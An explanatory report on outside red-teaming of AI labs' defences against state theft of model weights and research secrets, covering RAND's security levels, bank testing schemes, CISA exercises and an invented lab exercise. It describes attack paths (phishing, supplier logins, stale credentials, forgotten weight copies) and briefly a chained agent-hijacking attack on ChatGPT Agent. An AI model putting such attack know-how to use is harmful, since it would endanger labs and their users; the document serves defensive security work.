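# Third-party red-teaming of AI labs' security against state attackers

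## What is protected, who might steal it, and what a red team is

Third-party red-teaming of an AI lab is a security exercise in which an outside team attacks the lab, with its permission, in the way a foreign intelligence service might. An AI lab here means a company that trains the most capable AI models. The team targets what a spy would want to steal, including the model weights (the learned numbers that hold a model's abilities) and the research secrets behind them. It may get in through the lab's computers, staff, suppliers or buildings. If the team succeeds, the lab learns of a route that a real enemy could use or may already have used. If it fails, the lab also learns something, but people disagree about how much, in good part because they disagree about how closely a hired team can resemble a state.

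### Why weights and research secrets attract states

A lab uses chips, data and years of research to train a model, and the result is a file of numbers. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, starts from this point and cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival would have to repeat the whole process to rebuild such a model, but a thief could skip it by copying the file. According to RAND, the thief would then need only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure that the numbers fill. RAND estimated in 2024 that running the model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words), and said the thief might be able to infer the architecture from the file itself.

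The thief also escapes the lab's safeguards. When a lab offers a model over the internet, the weights stay on its servers and customers see only the answers, so the lab can block dangerous requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model elsewhere, where the lab cannot see or refuse requests. The lab may have trained the model itself to decline certain requests, but this gives limited protection because the thief can train the model further. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists such fine-tuning among the things that a holder of the weights can do immediately. The lab also cannot recall the stolen copy. In 2024, RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports about models from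 Meta and the French company Mistral.

None of this is unique to states. But RAND thought that future models might pose risks to national security, and that labs should therefore prepare for high-priority operations by nation states, a threat that commercial companies seldom discuss.

Research secrets are worth stealing because they can improve the thief's own models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call them algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. They report that between 2012 and 2023, such techniques halved the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year. A country short of advanced chips can make up part of the shortfall with better methods. One of their examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgments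 of a model's answers to train it further. A spy who obtained this method before publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every large language model their side trained from then on. A training method does little for someone without the chips, data and engineers to apply it, although they could still sell it to someone who has them.

Weights and insights are also stolen in different ways. Frontier weights already ran to terabytes in 2024, so a thief has to move a lot of data, which gives defenders some chance of noticing. An insight may fit into a few sentences. Participants in the workshop behind the 2026 study, which drew on 20 experts, thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism (the core of modern language models' design) could leak through an overheard phone call. They ranked human intelligence, meaning spies who recruit, bribe or chat with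 staff, as the highest-priority threat. An exercise that tests only whether terabytes can leave the data centre would miss most of the risk to insights. Whether the spread of a given insight does harm is contested, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no side.

### Five classes of attack and five levels of defence

RAND sorts attack operations into five classes, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5). It classifies operations rather than attackers because one intelligence service may run many routine operations and a single enormous one in the same year. Each class has a matching security level (SL1 to SL5), which describes a defence that should stop operations of that class. Operations in a higher class can do everything that those in a lower class can, and each security level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

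| Operation | People and time | Budget | What the attackers start with | Matching defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with some limited professional skill, several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | SL1 can likely stop them |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | A personal set of attack tools and servers | SL2 can likely stop most of them |
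| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with much less skill and money | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; in the insider's case, access to sensitive systems | SL3 can likely stop them |
| OC4: standard operations of leading state groups | 100 people with experience in hacking, spying and physical operations, one year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, the ability to intercept communications | SL4 can likely stop most of them |
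| OC5: top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The same state resources, plus access that the state has built up over decades | One could plausibly claim that SL5 stops most of them |

For a lab worried about state attackers, the important boundary is between SL3 and SL4. RAND designed SL3 to protect against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, a class that also includes well-resourced terrorist groups and industrial spies. OpenAI and Anthropic are roughly at SL3 or below, according to a December 2026 *Financial Times* report that Gupta summarised in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state groups. The top institutions can run operations of this size more than 100 times a year, so a lab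 could face one without being a top priority for any state. SL5 concerns the few operations that the most capable states make their top priorities.

Attackers at the two ends of the scale differ widely in their chances of success. In announcing the study, RAND (2024) gave the example of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software on which a model runs. An amateur might have less than a 20 percent chance of success, and the most capable state more than 80 percent. These estimates are for a single operation, and an attacker that fails can try again. If each operation had a 5 percent chance of success, twenty independent attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. (Real attempts are not independent, since defenders learn from the ones they notice, but persistence still helps.) The budgets in the table also need careful reading, because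 a state that has already built its tools pays little to reuse them, and the market price of a break-in is therefore a poor guide to what it costs a state.

RAND is also less certain about the top of the scale than the bottom, as its wording for SL5 suggests. The 32 experts it interviewed largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but they disagreed about fundamentals on SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND itself judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. These levels are hard to assess partly because, according to many of the national-security experts, the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Anyone who reasons from public cases will therefore underrate these attackers.

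A security level is therefore a judgment about what certain measures ought to achieve. RAND lists measures for each level but says the lists are not a complete standard or a compliance regime. A lab could believe in good faith that it had adopted every measure for SL4 and still have an old copy of the weights on a forgotten server. Extra, less secure copies are one of the 38 routes to the weights that RAND catalogues. Someone has to check the lab's actual systems, and a red team does this by attacking them.

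### Four activities that share a name

NIST, the US government's standards agency, defines a *red team* in its glossary as a group of people authorized to imitate a potential adversary's attack on an enterprise. The purpose is to demonstrate what a successful attack would do and to show what works for the defenders, whom NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach* calls the blue team. People also use "red-teaming" for several activities that would do little to help a lab learn whether a state could steal its weights. OpenAI provides examples of these other uses.

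Among people who work on AI, red-teaming commonly means prompting a model to see whether it will produce harmful output. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems*, OpenAI (2025) reported joint red-teaming with government institutes of its safeguards against biological misuse. This work tests what someone with ordinary access could use the model to do, not whether someone could steal it. Judging by their publications, the people who do this work have little contact with the red teams that break into organisations. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) compared 99 papers on red-teaming AI with 69 on red-teaming computer systems. All the AI papers described an attack on an AI component, and none reported network scanning or conventional hacking. None of the papers on computer systems described an attack on an AI component. Sinha and colleagues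 argue that the two fields should merge because real attackers take the easiest path, whichever field it belongs to.

A penetration test looks for ways around the security of a defined target, such as an application, a system or a network (University at Albany, 2019). It is usually short, and the defenders usually know about it. OpenAI's nearest published example is the work of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. In 2025 CAISI's team found two new flaws in it. The team at first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a method for hijacking the AI agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated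 the user on other websites. OpenAI calls this red-teaming, and the chain of steps does resemble it, but the target was one product and the flaws exposed the customer's session. They have no obvious bearing on where OpenAI keeps its weights or who can reach them.

In a bug bounty, the lab publishes rules and pays outsiders for the flaws they report, without choosing the testers. OpenAI's security bounty is open to security researchers, ethical hackers and enthusiasts from anywhere. Its rules on the Bugcrowd platform exclude harmful model output, on the grounds that a model's tendency to misbehave is not a discrete bug that an engineer can fix directly. OpenAI also runs a separate safety bounty, which excludes general jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's restrictions) and redirects reports of unauthorised access to the security bounty. A bounty gets many people to test the lab's public-facing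 systems, but it works poorly for tests that need secrecy or patience, and a lab can hardly invite the public to try bribing its engineers.

In an adversary simulation, a team adopts the aims, resources and methods of a particular kind of attacker and chooses its own route to what that attacker would want. NIST's nearest term is *red team exercise*, which it defines as a simulated attempt to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes under realistic conditions. Suppose OpenAI hires an outside team to obtain a copy of the weights of an unreleased model. The team might begin with a supplier, use what it finds there to obtain an employee's credentials, and move from the employee's account towards the servers that hold the weights. Each step might look minor to a tester who found it in isolation, but together the steps form an attack path, a chain that leads from outside the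 organisation to the thing it protects.

Because of this chain, "red team" below means adversary simulation unless the text says otherwise. RAND lists 38 ways to reach the weights, in nine categories that include unauthorised code, stolen credentials, wiretaps, physical entry and human intelligence. It warns that heavy investment against one category does not make up for a gap in another. A lab could have a well-behaved model, pass a penetration test and run an active bug bounty, and still lose the weights through a contractor.

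### What "third party" adds

A lab can run an adversary simulation with its own staff, but in 2024 RAND listed third-party red-teaming among the measures labs should adopt first. Few labs had it in place, though RAND thought it feasible within a year. RAND's benchmarks call for an elite external team at SL3 and above.

Outsiders have no stake in the defences, since none of them designed the access controls, argued for their budget or will look bad if they fail. They also bring a fresh view, whereas the builders of a system tend to test it against the attacks they had in mind when they built it. RAND worried that one security team's idiosyncratic view could have consequences far beyond its own company. A related error is mirror-imaging, which the University at Albany glossary defines as assuming that an adversary shares the analyst's outlook, goals and way of making decisions. Hiring outsiders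 reduces the risk from one team's idiosyncratic view more reliably than it reduces mirror-imaging, because commercial testers who share the lab's professional culture may well imagine a foreign service that thinks as they do.

An outside team still has a client. If the lab is paying, the team may hope for another contract, which gives it some reason to soften unwelcome findings. The lab also has a large say in what the team can find. Sinha and colleagues set out a division of duties in which the host organisation defines the scope, the attackers to imitate and the reports it wants, in a document called the rules of engagement. The red team contributes its experience but puts the host's goals first. There are good reasons for this, since the team may do damage and needs legal protection. But if a lab puts its suppliers out of bounds, the report will contain no findings about them, and a reader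 who knows only that the lab "passed an external red team" can't tell that they were excluded. A government team does not necessarily avoid this problem, since CAISI's work with OpenAI rests on a voluntary agreement.

There are three common views on what to do about this. The first is that a lab claiming protection against states should have to be tested by elite outside teams. The second is that governments should play the attacker, because only they have the intelligence, tools and legal powers to do it convincingly. The third is that work on architecture and controls should come first, because attacking a system with known holes mostly confirms that the holes exist.

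The disagreement is about four issues. First, a hired team has to stand in for an operation of 100 or 1,000 people, and views differ on how closely it can. Second, AI agents that carry out attacks with little human help could narrow that gap, or could strengthen real states just as much. Third, a finding protects nothing until the lab fixes the underlying cause, which it may not do. Fourth, regulators, customers and governments may want to rely on results that the lab has strong reasons to keep secret.

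## How a simulated state attack is run, step by step

The most detailed public instructions for attacking an organisation with its consent come from bank supervisors. British financial regulators have run a scheme called CBEST since 2014, and participants follow the 2024 edition of the Bank of England's guide, *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*. Supervisors in the European Union have a similar scheme, TIBER-EU, whose current rules are in the European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025). Both schemes use threat-led tests, which are simulated attacks on live systems, with scenarios drawn from intelligence about real attackers.

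The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires the largest banks, classed as "significant" institutions, to go through such a test at least every three years, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025), a law firm's summary. The technical standards are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025). The ECB has built DORA's requirements into TIBER-EU, so a bank can follow the framework to meet them. The ECB also says that organisations of any type or size can use TIBER-EU, so an AI lab could adopt it voluntarily.

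The best public evidence of how an exercise goes in practice comes from two accounts by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, which is unrelated to the AI institute CAISI). One describes a simulated attack on a large federal agency. The other, *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024), describes a simulated attack on a critical-infrastructure organisation, a category that includes power and water. CISA named neither target.

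### Who takes part, and for how long

The organisation under test appoints a control team, a few senior people who manage the exercise and can stop it at any time. Everyone else on the defending side, including suppliers' staff, belongs to the blue team and is not told about the test. One outside firm, the intelligence provider, studies the likely attackers, and another, the red team, carries out the attack. The ECB requires an outside intelligence provider and strongly encourages an outside red team. A bank may use its own testers in exceptional cases, unless it is classed as significant.

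A test manager from the supervising authority also sits in on the important decisions. The test manager can refuse to recognise the test if, for example, someone breaks its secrecy or there are strong signs of foul play, but does not run the test and is not responsible for its results. An AI lab that copied TIBER-EU on its own initiative would have nobody in this role unless it invited someone.

To keep the test secret, the ECB wants the control team's members at the top of the chain through which staff report security incidents. If the defenders catch the red team and raise the alarm, the report then reaches someone who knows about the exercise before anyone calls the police. All the parties use a code name for the organisation, because even the test's existence is sensitive.

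The Bank of England and the ECB give these durations:

| Phase | TIBER-EU | CBEST (indicative) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal, scope and contracts | Up to 6 months | About 6 weeks |
| Intelligence and scenarios | 4 to 6 weeks | About 10 weeks |
| Attack plan | 2 to 3 weeks | Part of the 14 weeks below |
| Attack | At least 12 weeks | About 14 weeks, including planning and review |
| Replay, reports and plan for fixes | Up to 18 weeks, plus the time the test manager needs to assess the reports | About 4 weeks |

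The CBEST phases add up to 34 weeks, or just under eight months, but the Bank of England finds that projects take 9 to 12 months on average. A TIBER-EU test that used all the time allowed would take well over a year, and in both frameworks the attack itself takes up a fairly small part of the time.

### Choosing the goal and the adversary

The organisation first chooses the attackers' targets. Under TIBER-EU, the control team lists the critical functions (the ECB thinks ten is enough), the systems that support each function, and at least one "flag" for each system. A flag is an objective the red team has to reach, such as reading confidential data or gaining the ability to alter it. The board should approve the list. At an AI lab, one flag might be to access a file in the store that holds the model weights, and another might be to access the design notes for an unreleased model.

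This phase can take six months, largely because hiring the two firms and agreeing the scope are slow. It is also when an organisation can most easily arrange a flattering result. The Bank of England tells testers to report a client that appears to be manipulating the process, for example by leaving out vulnerable systems, warning the defenders or pressing the testers for a positive report. The scope can also have unintended gaps. Both schemes include suppliers that important systems depend on, but a supplier has to agree to be tested, so the ECB recommends writing permission into suppliers' contracts. Without that permission, a lab that trains its models in someone else's data centre would have to exclude part of the route a spy might take.

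The intelligence provider then investigates who would attack this organisation, how they would do it, and what they would find if they looked at it from outside. For the last question, it searches for leaked passwords, exposed machines, revealing posts by employees and ways into the buildings. The Bank of England advises against direct contact with the target where possible, since a clumsy search could alert the defenders months before the attack begins.

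A hired firm has less time than a foreign intelligence service and must obey the law, so the client offsets some of this disadvantage by telling the firm about internal systems and recent attacks. The ECB allows this only if an advanced attacker with more time and no legal or ethical limits could have obtained the same information. Nobody can check that condition precisely, and a generous control team may reveal information a spy would never have learned. The ECB still thinks organisations gain more from the test when they share more.

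If the provider finds a serious hole during its research, the client may close it at once under CBEST. The testers can then simulate the hole during the attack, so that they are not put at a disadvantage by having found it.

The provider uses this material to write a long list of scenarios, each with an attacker, a motive and a route. In TIBER-EU, the leader of the control team picks at least three, which together must cover information theft, data tampering and service interruption. An AI lab that cares mainly about theft would probably want a different balance, although tampering with weights is also a threat.

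Scenarios taken from known attacks are less suited to simulating states, because an intelligence provider working mainly from commercial and open sources will know little about state operations that never became public. TIBER-EU partly addresses this by letting one of the three scenarios, called scenario-X, use methods that the provider expects but nobody has yet seen. CBEST requires the parties to consider malicious insiders and attacks through suppliers in every test. This seems especially sensible for research secrets, which a spy may get simply by talking to staff.

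### Agreeing the rules and the legal cover

Breaking into someone's computers is normally a crime, so CBEST testers must have permission for every system in scope to comply with the Computer Misuse Act, the British law on unauthorised access. US law, however, lets CISA look for weaknesses in federal agencies' systems without advance notice or the agencies' authorisation, but it tests critical infrastructure only on request.

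The contracts also set confidentiality standards for the testers, protect the parties if something goes wrong, require the testers to destroy data afterwards, and list forbidden acts. The ECB's list includes unauthorised destruction of equipment, intentionally interrupting critical functions, blackmail, and threatening or bribing employees. A foreign intelligence service might well blackmail, threaten or bribe a researcher, so the exercise can only approximate those tactics.

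A lab that wants to know whether an intruder could get into its offices would have to say so in the contract. TIBER-EU allows the red team to enter premises or plant a device if the organisation formally consents and nobody breaks the law. The Bank of England gives physical attacks as an example of what a CBEST test may leave out.

In TIBER-EU, the red team spends two or three weeks turning the scenarios into a plan, which both the control team and the test manager approve. The plan covers the expected attack path for each scenario, the methods the red team may use, the dates by which it should reach certain points, and the help it may need if it misses them. The main danger is that the red team will damage the systems it is working on, which the organisation depends on. The ECB asks for a check beforehand that backups exist and that staff can restore them.

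### Attacking without the defenders' knowledge

Under the current TIBER-EU framework, the attack lasts at least 12 weeks. In that time the red team has to get in, move through the organisation to the flags and get out again. It meets the control team and the test manager at least once a week, and the ECB recommends daily contact. If an obstacle blocks the plan, the testers should look for another way, as a real attacker would.

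CISA's attack on the federal agency lasted longer. The exercise took about eight months of 2023, three of which the team spent working openly with the defenders, leaving about five for the attack. CISA set out to imitate a sophisticated state. The team first entered through a web server with a known flaw that the agency had left unpatched for three months. This gave it access to one part of the network, including sensitive databases, but no credentials for the main Windows network. It got into that network separately by sending deceptive emails to employees who dealt with the public, one of whom was fooled.

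Once inside, the team found a file of passwords that a former employee had left on a shared drive. Two of the accounts had extensive privileges, and nobody had changed their passwords in over eight years. The team eventually took control of the whole Windows network and reached the agency's most sensitive servers. It then used the agency's links with partner organisations to reach a machine at another federal body. CISA notes that ordinary audits rarely test such paths between organisations, partly because of legal agreements and questions about who owns the network.

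The defenders noticed none of this. A bug in one of the team's tools produced 8 gigabytes of continuous traffic in a single afternoon, and the agency's monitoring did not flag it. Eight gigabytes is less than a hundredth the size of a frontier model's weights, but far more than someone stealing research secrets would need to transfer.

CISA's team did not need advanced techniques, because the agency had not applied an available patch to its web server and had left passwords in a file. A much weaker attacker would probably have succeeded too, so the exercise is limited evidence of what a state could do. A better-maintained organisation would have forced the team to use more of its skill, which would have made the result more informative about states.

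The critical-infrastructure exercise was shorter, at about three months, and the defenders did better. The CISA team began with no inside knowledge and sent deceptive emails to 13 people. One recipient ran two malicious files, but a security control the team had not known about stopped the attack. The team then searched the organisation's internet-facing machines and found an old service with a known flaw. It also found a web shell, a hidden means of running commands from outside, on the same server. The control team's best guess was that an earlier group of outside security testers had left it there. The organisation's defenders had already reported the flaw, but its leaders had not treated it as a priority.

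The team used the web shell to enter the internal network, then took over the Windows network and several sensitive business systems. It had also told the control team about the entry point immediately, and CISA then sent the organisation a formal warning because any criminal could have used the same hole. The warning prompted the defenders to start looking for intruders. They took the website off the internet but left the server running, and declared an incident a week later. Over several weeks, they removed the team from all but four machines and delayed its access to many sensitive systems. They succeeded mostly on the Linux servers and did little to challenge the team in the Windows part of the network.

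The defenders might have found nothing without the warning, so the exercise is poor evidence of their ability to detect a secret attack and better evidence of what they could do once they knew where to start. The testers had little choice about warning them. At the federal agency, where the team had also promptly reported the flaw it used to get in, the defenders took more than two weeks to apply the patch, and in that time someone published working attack code for the same flaw. A red team that finds such a flaw has to weigh the realism of the exercise against the chance that a criminal will find it too, and should normally report it.

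Unlike a real attack, an exercise can also be changed or stopped by agreement. CISA's team and the control team eventually told the infrastructure organisation's defenders to stop blocking the intruders and only report what they saw, so that the exercise could continue. Similarly, the ECB provides that if a defender catches the red team beyond doubt, the control team proposes a way to continue in secret. If there is none, the two sides may work together openly as a last resort. This open period counts towards the 12 weeks, so an attack reported as lasting 12 weeks may have been secret for only part of that time. If either side finds a real intruder, the control team may suspend the exercise.

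### Handing over a foothold

When a red team runs out of time or gets stuck, the control team may give it some access or information so it can reach the next stage. TIBER-EU calls this a leg-up, and CBEST calls it de-chaining, because the testers skip a link in the chain. In both schemes, the supervising authority has to agree to the help. An assumed breach works the same way, except that the team receives its foothold at the start.

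The control team has to prepare for this in advance. If it asks for a new account in a hurry, the colleagues who create it may guess that a test is under way, and a slow request uses up the red team's remaining weeks. The ECB does not allow the control team to hand over the flag itself or switch off security controls. For an insider scenario, the Bank of England suggests involving real staff and using real user profiles and working devices, since an account created for the test may look strange to the defenders.

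The red team must record any help it gets from the lab, because that help changes what its later results mean. If the lab gives the team an employee's account and the team reaches the weights two days later, the lab learns that someone with that account could reach them, but not whether an outsider could get the account. Without help, though, the team could spend twelve weeks on the outer defenses and learn nothing about the ones inside.

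### Stopping, replaying and reporting

If a step would do harm, the red team proves that it could take the step without taking it. The Bank of England lets testers reach a position from which they could launch a destructive attack and go no further, though it acknowledges that this has less impact than a full test. At the infrastructure organisation, CISA's team sent the control team screenshots to prove that it had reached the sensitive systems. An AI lab has an extra reason for restraint, because copying the real weights would be convincing proof but would also leave another copy for someone to steal.

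Before finishing, the team can also make itself easier to catch. After reaching its objectives at the federal agency, the CISA team switched to other tools and often less sophisticated methods to attract attention. This lets the defenders learn something even if they missed the main attack, and it shows roughly how conspicuous an intruder has to be before they respond.

Afterwards the control team tells the defenders about the test. In TIBER-EU the red team has four weeks to write its report. The defenders then go through their records and write their own report, matching what they saw against what the attackers did. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, the two sides meet to replay it one step at a time. They also hold a joint "purple team" session to discuss routes the red team did not take. The Bank of England asks its testers for an opinion on what they could have achieved with more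 time and resources. That opinion is useful, but it is an untested professional guess.

A replay depends on logs. CISA's team deliberately left the federal agency's logs intact, which a real intruder might not do. Even so, the agency could work out the full extent of the break-in only by analysing together its logs from individual machines, internal traffic, outgoing traffic and logins. If an organisation deletes its logs after a few weeks, the defenders may be unable to tell whether they missed an alert or never received one.

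The testers must also remove their tools and hidden entrances, while the organisation changes any passwords they obtained. The ECB prefers to leave this cleanup until after the replay, but the web shell at the infrastructure organisation shows the risk of forgetting it.

Finally, the control team writes a summary and a plan for fixing the causes of what the red team found. TIBER-EU allows up to eight weeks for this. The supervising authority then signs an attestation that the test followed the rules. Neither scheme has a pass mark. Together, these documents amount to instructions for breaking in, so both schemes require machine names and similar details to be removed from the versions that go to the authorities.

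### An invented exercise at an AI lab

The following exercise is invented but uses the TIBER-EU durations. An AI lab wants to know whether a foreign intelligence service could reach the weights of its newest model. It forms a five-person control team and hires an intelligence firm and a red team.

The red team tries to reach a decoy file instead of the real weights. An engineer on the control team makes a file of the same size and format as the weights, fills it with meaningless numbers and hides a phrase in it. The file goes into the same store as the real weights, under the same restrictions. The red team proves that it reached the file by reporting the phrase. The defenders do not know that the file is worthless, so they have no reason to treat an alert about it differently from an alert about the real weights.

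| Week | Who | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | Control team | Sets the goal, plants the decoy and signs contracts. Three suppliers agree to take part. The cloud company refuses, so its own systems are out of scope. |
| 9–13 | Intelligence firm | Studies a foreign service and the lab's public traces. Writes three scenarios: a supplier, a recruited researcher and the office building. |
| 14–15 | Red team | Writes the attack plan. The rules forbid bribery and copying real weights. |
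| 16 | Red team | Maps the lab's internet-facing systems. |
| 17 | Red team | Sends deceptive emails to 12 employees. Two give away their passwords, but the lab also requires a physical security key. |
| 18 | Red team | Tries to enter the office. The receptionist turns the tester away. |
| 19 | Red team | Tricks an employee of a hardware-repair supplier into giving up a login. |
| 20 | Red team | Uses the login at the lab. It opens the repair-booking page and also the engineers' internal document system. |
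| 21 | Red team | Reads the documents and learns which research groups work with the weights. |
| 22 | Red team | Gets no further. |
| 23 | Control team | Hands over a researcher's account and laptop, to stand in for a recruited employee. |
| 24 | Red team | Finds that the account still opens the files of a project the researcher left a year ago. |
| 25 | Red team | Follows a note in those files to a test server with a copy of the entire weights store. Reads the phrase in the decoy, stops and calls the control team. |
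| 26 | Both | The control team closes the server, calling it maintenance. The red team tries the original store and fails. |
| 27 | Red team | Makes noise on purpose. The defenders notice on the second day. |
| 28–31 | Red team | Writes its report. |
| 32–35 | Blue team | Learns of the exercise in week 28, receives the report and searches its own records. |
| 36–37 | Red and blue teams | Replay the attack, hold the joint session and clean up. |
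| 38–45 | Control team | Writes the summary and the plan for fixes, and takes both to the board. |

The red team needed help to reach the decoy from outside. It used the supplier's login to get as far as the document system, and the control team helped it through the next part of the path in week 23. A foreign intelligence service would have had to recruit a researcher or steal an account instead, and the exercise did not measure how hard that would be. The control team also did not let the red team copy the decoy out of the building's network, because the decoy was stored next to the real weights and someone might have taken the wrong file. The lab therefore still does not know whether its defenders would notice terabytes of data leaving the network.

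The summary lists four findings.

1. A supplier's login opened an internal system. The repair company needed one page for booking visits, but the lab had given its account the same basic rights as an employee's. The red team got this far without any help.

2. There was an unlogged copy of the weights. An engineer had set up a nightly copy for a test and forgotten to switch it off. Because the server kept no record of who read its files, the lab cannot tell whether anyone else had found them first.

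3. Nobody followed up an alert. When the red team used the supplier's login in week 20, the monitoring system flagged an unfamiliar location. The analyst on the night shift left it for the day shift, who never opened it. The red team could not have known this, and the defenders discovered it only when they searched their records for the replay.

4. A researcher had more access than the job needed. The control team chose the account because it looked ordinary, and did not know that it still opened the old project's files. Managers at the lab had to approve new access, but no one had the task of removing it when people changed projects.

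## The case for requiring elite outside teams

The argument for compulsory outside testing roughly begins with what happened in the invented exercise, where the red team found a copy of the weights that no list of the lab's security measures would have revealed. Sella Nevo, the first author of RAND's study, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, that nobody has a good way to establish from first principles that a system is secure. The field mostly advances when someone finds a new kind of flaw and others work out how to close it. A checklist isn't enough, because one badly written line of code can defeat every measure on it. Nevo thought one of the best things a lab could do was to let a very talented team try to steal the weights and see whether it succeeded.

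Outside red-teaming was one of eight measures that RAND (2024) wanted labs to treat as urgent, and RAND specified that the team should reasonably simulate the attackers the lab is worried about. The only measure it singled out as harder than the rest was confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect the weights while a model is running. (One of the study's authors has a commercial interest in such advice. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, Dan Lahav is chief executive of that firm, which specialises in cybersecurity evaluations.)

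RAND offered this as advice and didn't specify which labs or models need which level of protection. Anyone who wants to require it has to argue that a lab shouldn't judge its own security. The main reason is that a stolen model can hurt people who have no say in the lab's budget, so a lab that weighs only its own losses may spend less on testing than everyone else would want.

Labs' own safety commitments are another reason to require outside teams. RAND cites Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, both from 2023, which tie safety requirements to a model's capabilities and risks. RAND argues that such documents work only if people outside the lab also understand how its measures translate into actual security. If the lab alone decides that its security is good enough for its next model, it is in effect giving itself permission to go ahead. Nevo similarly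 argued about red-teaming that a company's employees can't be the only people vouching for its security when the assessment affects what the company is allowed to do.

The requirement could apply only to labs that claim to be protected against state attackers, or only to models that would be dangerous if stolen. RAND sees no value in guarding copies of a model whose weights are already public, and it acknowledges a lively debate about whether, and how much, other models need protection.

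### Testing at each security level

RAND makes the testing more demanding as the security level rises.

| Level | Testing that RAND calls for |
|---|---|
| SL1 | The lab's own security team looks for flaws at least once a year |
| SL2 | An accredited outside organisation reviews the system and runs a penetration test before the lab treats it as secure; the lab runs a bug bounty and sends its staff mock phishing emails |
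| SL3 | The security team runs continuous penetration tests, and the lab also tests its buildings; an elite outside team carries out "advanced red-teaming" |
| SL4 | The outside team has a proven record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services; testers attack the physical site that holds the weights; researchers keep looking for new attacks on the software through which staff use the weights; people and automated programs try to get data out from inside the store |
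| SL5 | A dedicated team of top specialists searches for unknown flaws that could expose the weights |

RAND does not say how much a lab should spend on advanced red-teaming or how often to repeat it, though it gives numbers elsewhere. At SL3, for example, it calls for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the company's headcount, whichever is larger. A regulator who wanted to turn the benchmark into a rule would have to specify the budget and frequency.

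SL3 is meant to stop attacks with budgets of up to $1 million, which is a rough guide to what a test should cost. That is a little over 1 percent of the reported cost of training GPT-4, so a test on this scale would be a minor expense for a leading lab. The right interval between tests is harder to settle. Significant European banks must be tested at least every three years, but OpenAI said in *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) that its technology had already surpassed where it stood six months earlier. If a lab's systems change at anything like that pace, the results of a three-year-old test would be out of date.

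RAND puts most of the detail in its requirements at SL3, the level for crime syndicates and insiders. At SL4, which covers leading state groups, it adds only one new qualification for the outside team, a record against foreign intelligence services, perhaps because RAND's experts disagreed about what the higher levels need. A lab that hired a team matching the SL3 description could fairly say that it had tested itself against criminals and insiders, but it would have to show more to say that it had tested itself against a state.

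### What makes red-teaming "advanced"

RAND's description of advanced red-teaming has six parts, the first of which is an elite external team. RAND has in mind people who have worked at places such as Google's Project Zero, which hunts for zero-days (software flaws that the maker does not know about or has not yet fixed). They should know how state groups operate and have a record of finding and exploiting flaws. Nevo adds that the team needs people who can break into buildings and manipulate staff, as well as hackers.

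A bug bounty is unlikely to attract people with the skills of an elite team. OpenAI raised its top reward from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, but RAND found that individual zero-days sell for between $10,000 and $2.5 million. The comparison is loose, because the highest prices go to flaws in widely used software, whereas the bounty covers OpenAI's own systems. Still, someone who can find the most valuable flaws can earn more from other work.

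RAND also wants the team to have substantial funding so that it can carry out complicated attacks. Nevo caricatured the alternative as a client who asks someone to hack its system for 30 minutes and then feels secure for the next five years. He thought a poorly resourced test could do harm by giving the lab a false sense of security.

The lab then gives the team access to its design and code. A spy would normally start with neither, but RAND assumes that some attackers at this level will have spent more time studying a system than its own developers have, and a hired team with a few months can't match that. This access lets the team spend its time attacking the system instead of working out how it is built.

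To test insider threats, the lab gives the team an employee's credentials. Nevo illustrated the size of this threat with a hypothetical lab where 50 employees can read the weights and the chief executive is 98 percent confident that any given one of them wouldn't steal them. If the employees act independently, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 percent. Nevo doubted that any chief executive could honestly claim even 98 percent confidence about so many people.

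Giving testers an employee's credentials shows how far a dishonest employee could get, but not whether anyone would notice. RAND suggests that the lab's own security team stage attacks on staff to see whether they report them, which would cover part of this gap. That seems well worth doing. RAND cites a US Department of Defense study of employees convicted of taking data, in which people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 percent of cases.

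"Expanded access" means that the team can ask for any further access or information it needs to test a different part of the system. This resembles the leg-ups that bank supervisors allow, but Nevo defines the help more strictly. He suggests giving the team a few cards, say three, and letting it play each one to declare that it has overcome a system, as if it had a zero-day for that system. The lab provides the cards because it believes a capable attacker would have such flaws. If the team then reaches the weights, the lab can't object that a real attacker would have failed without the cards.

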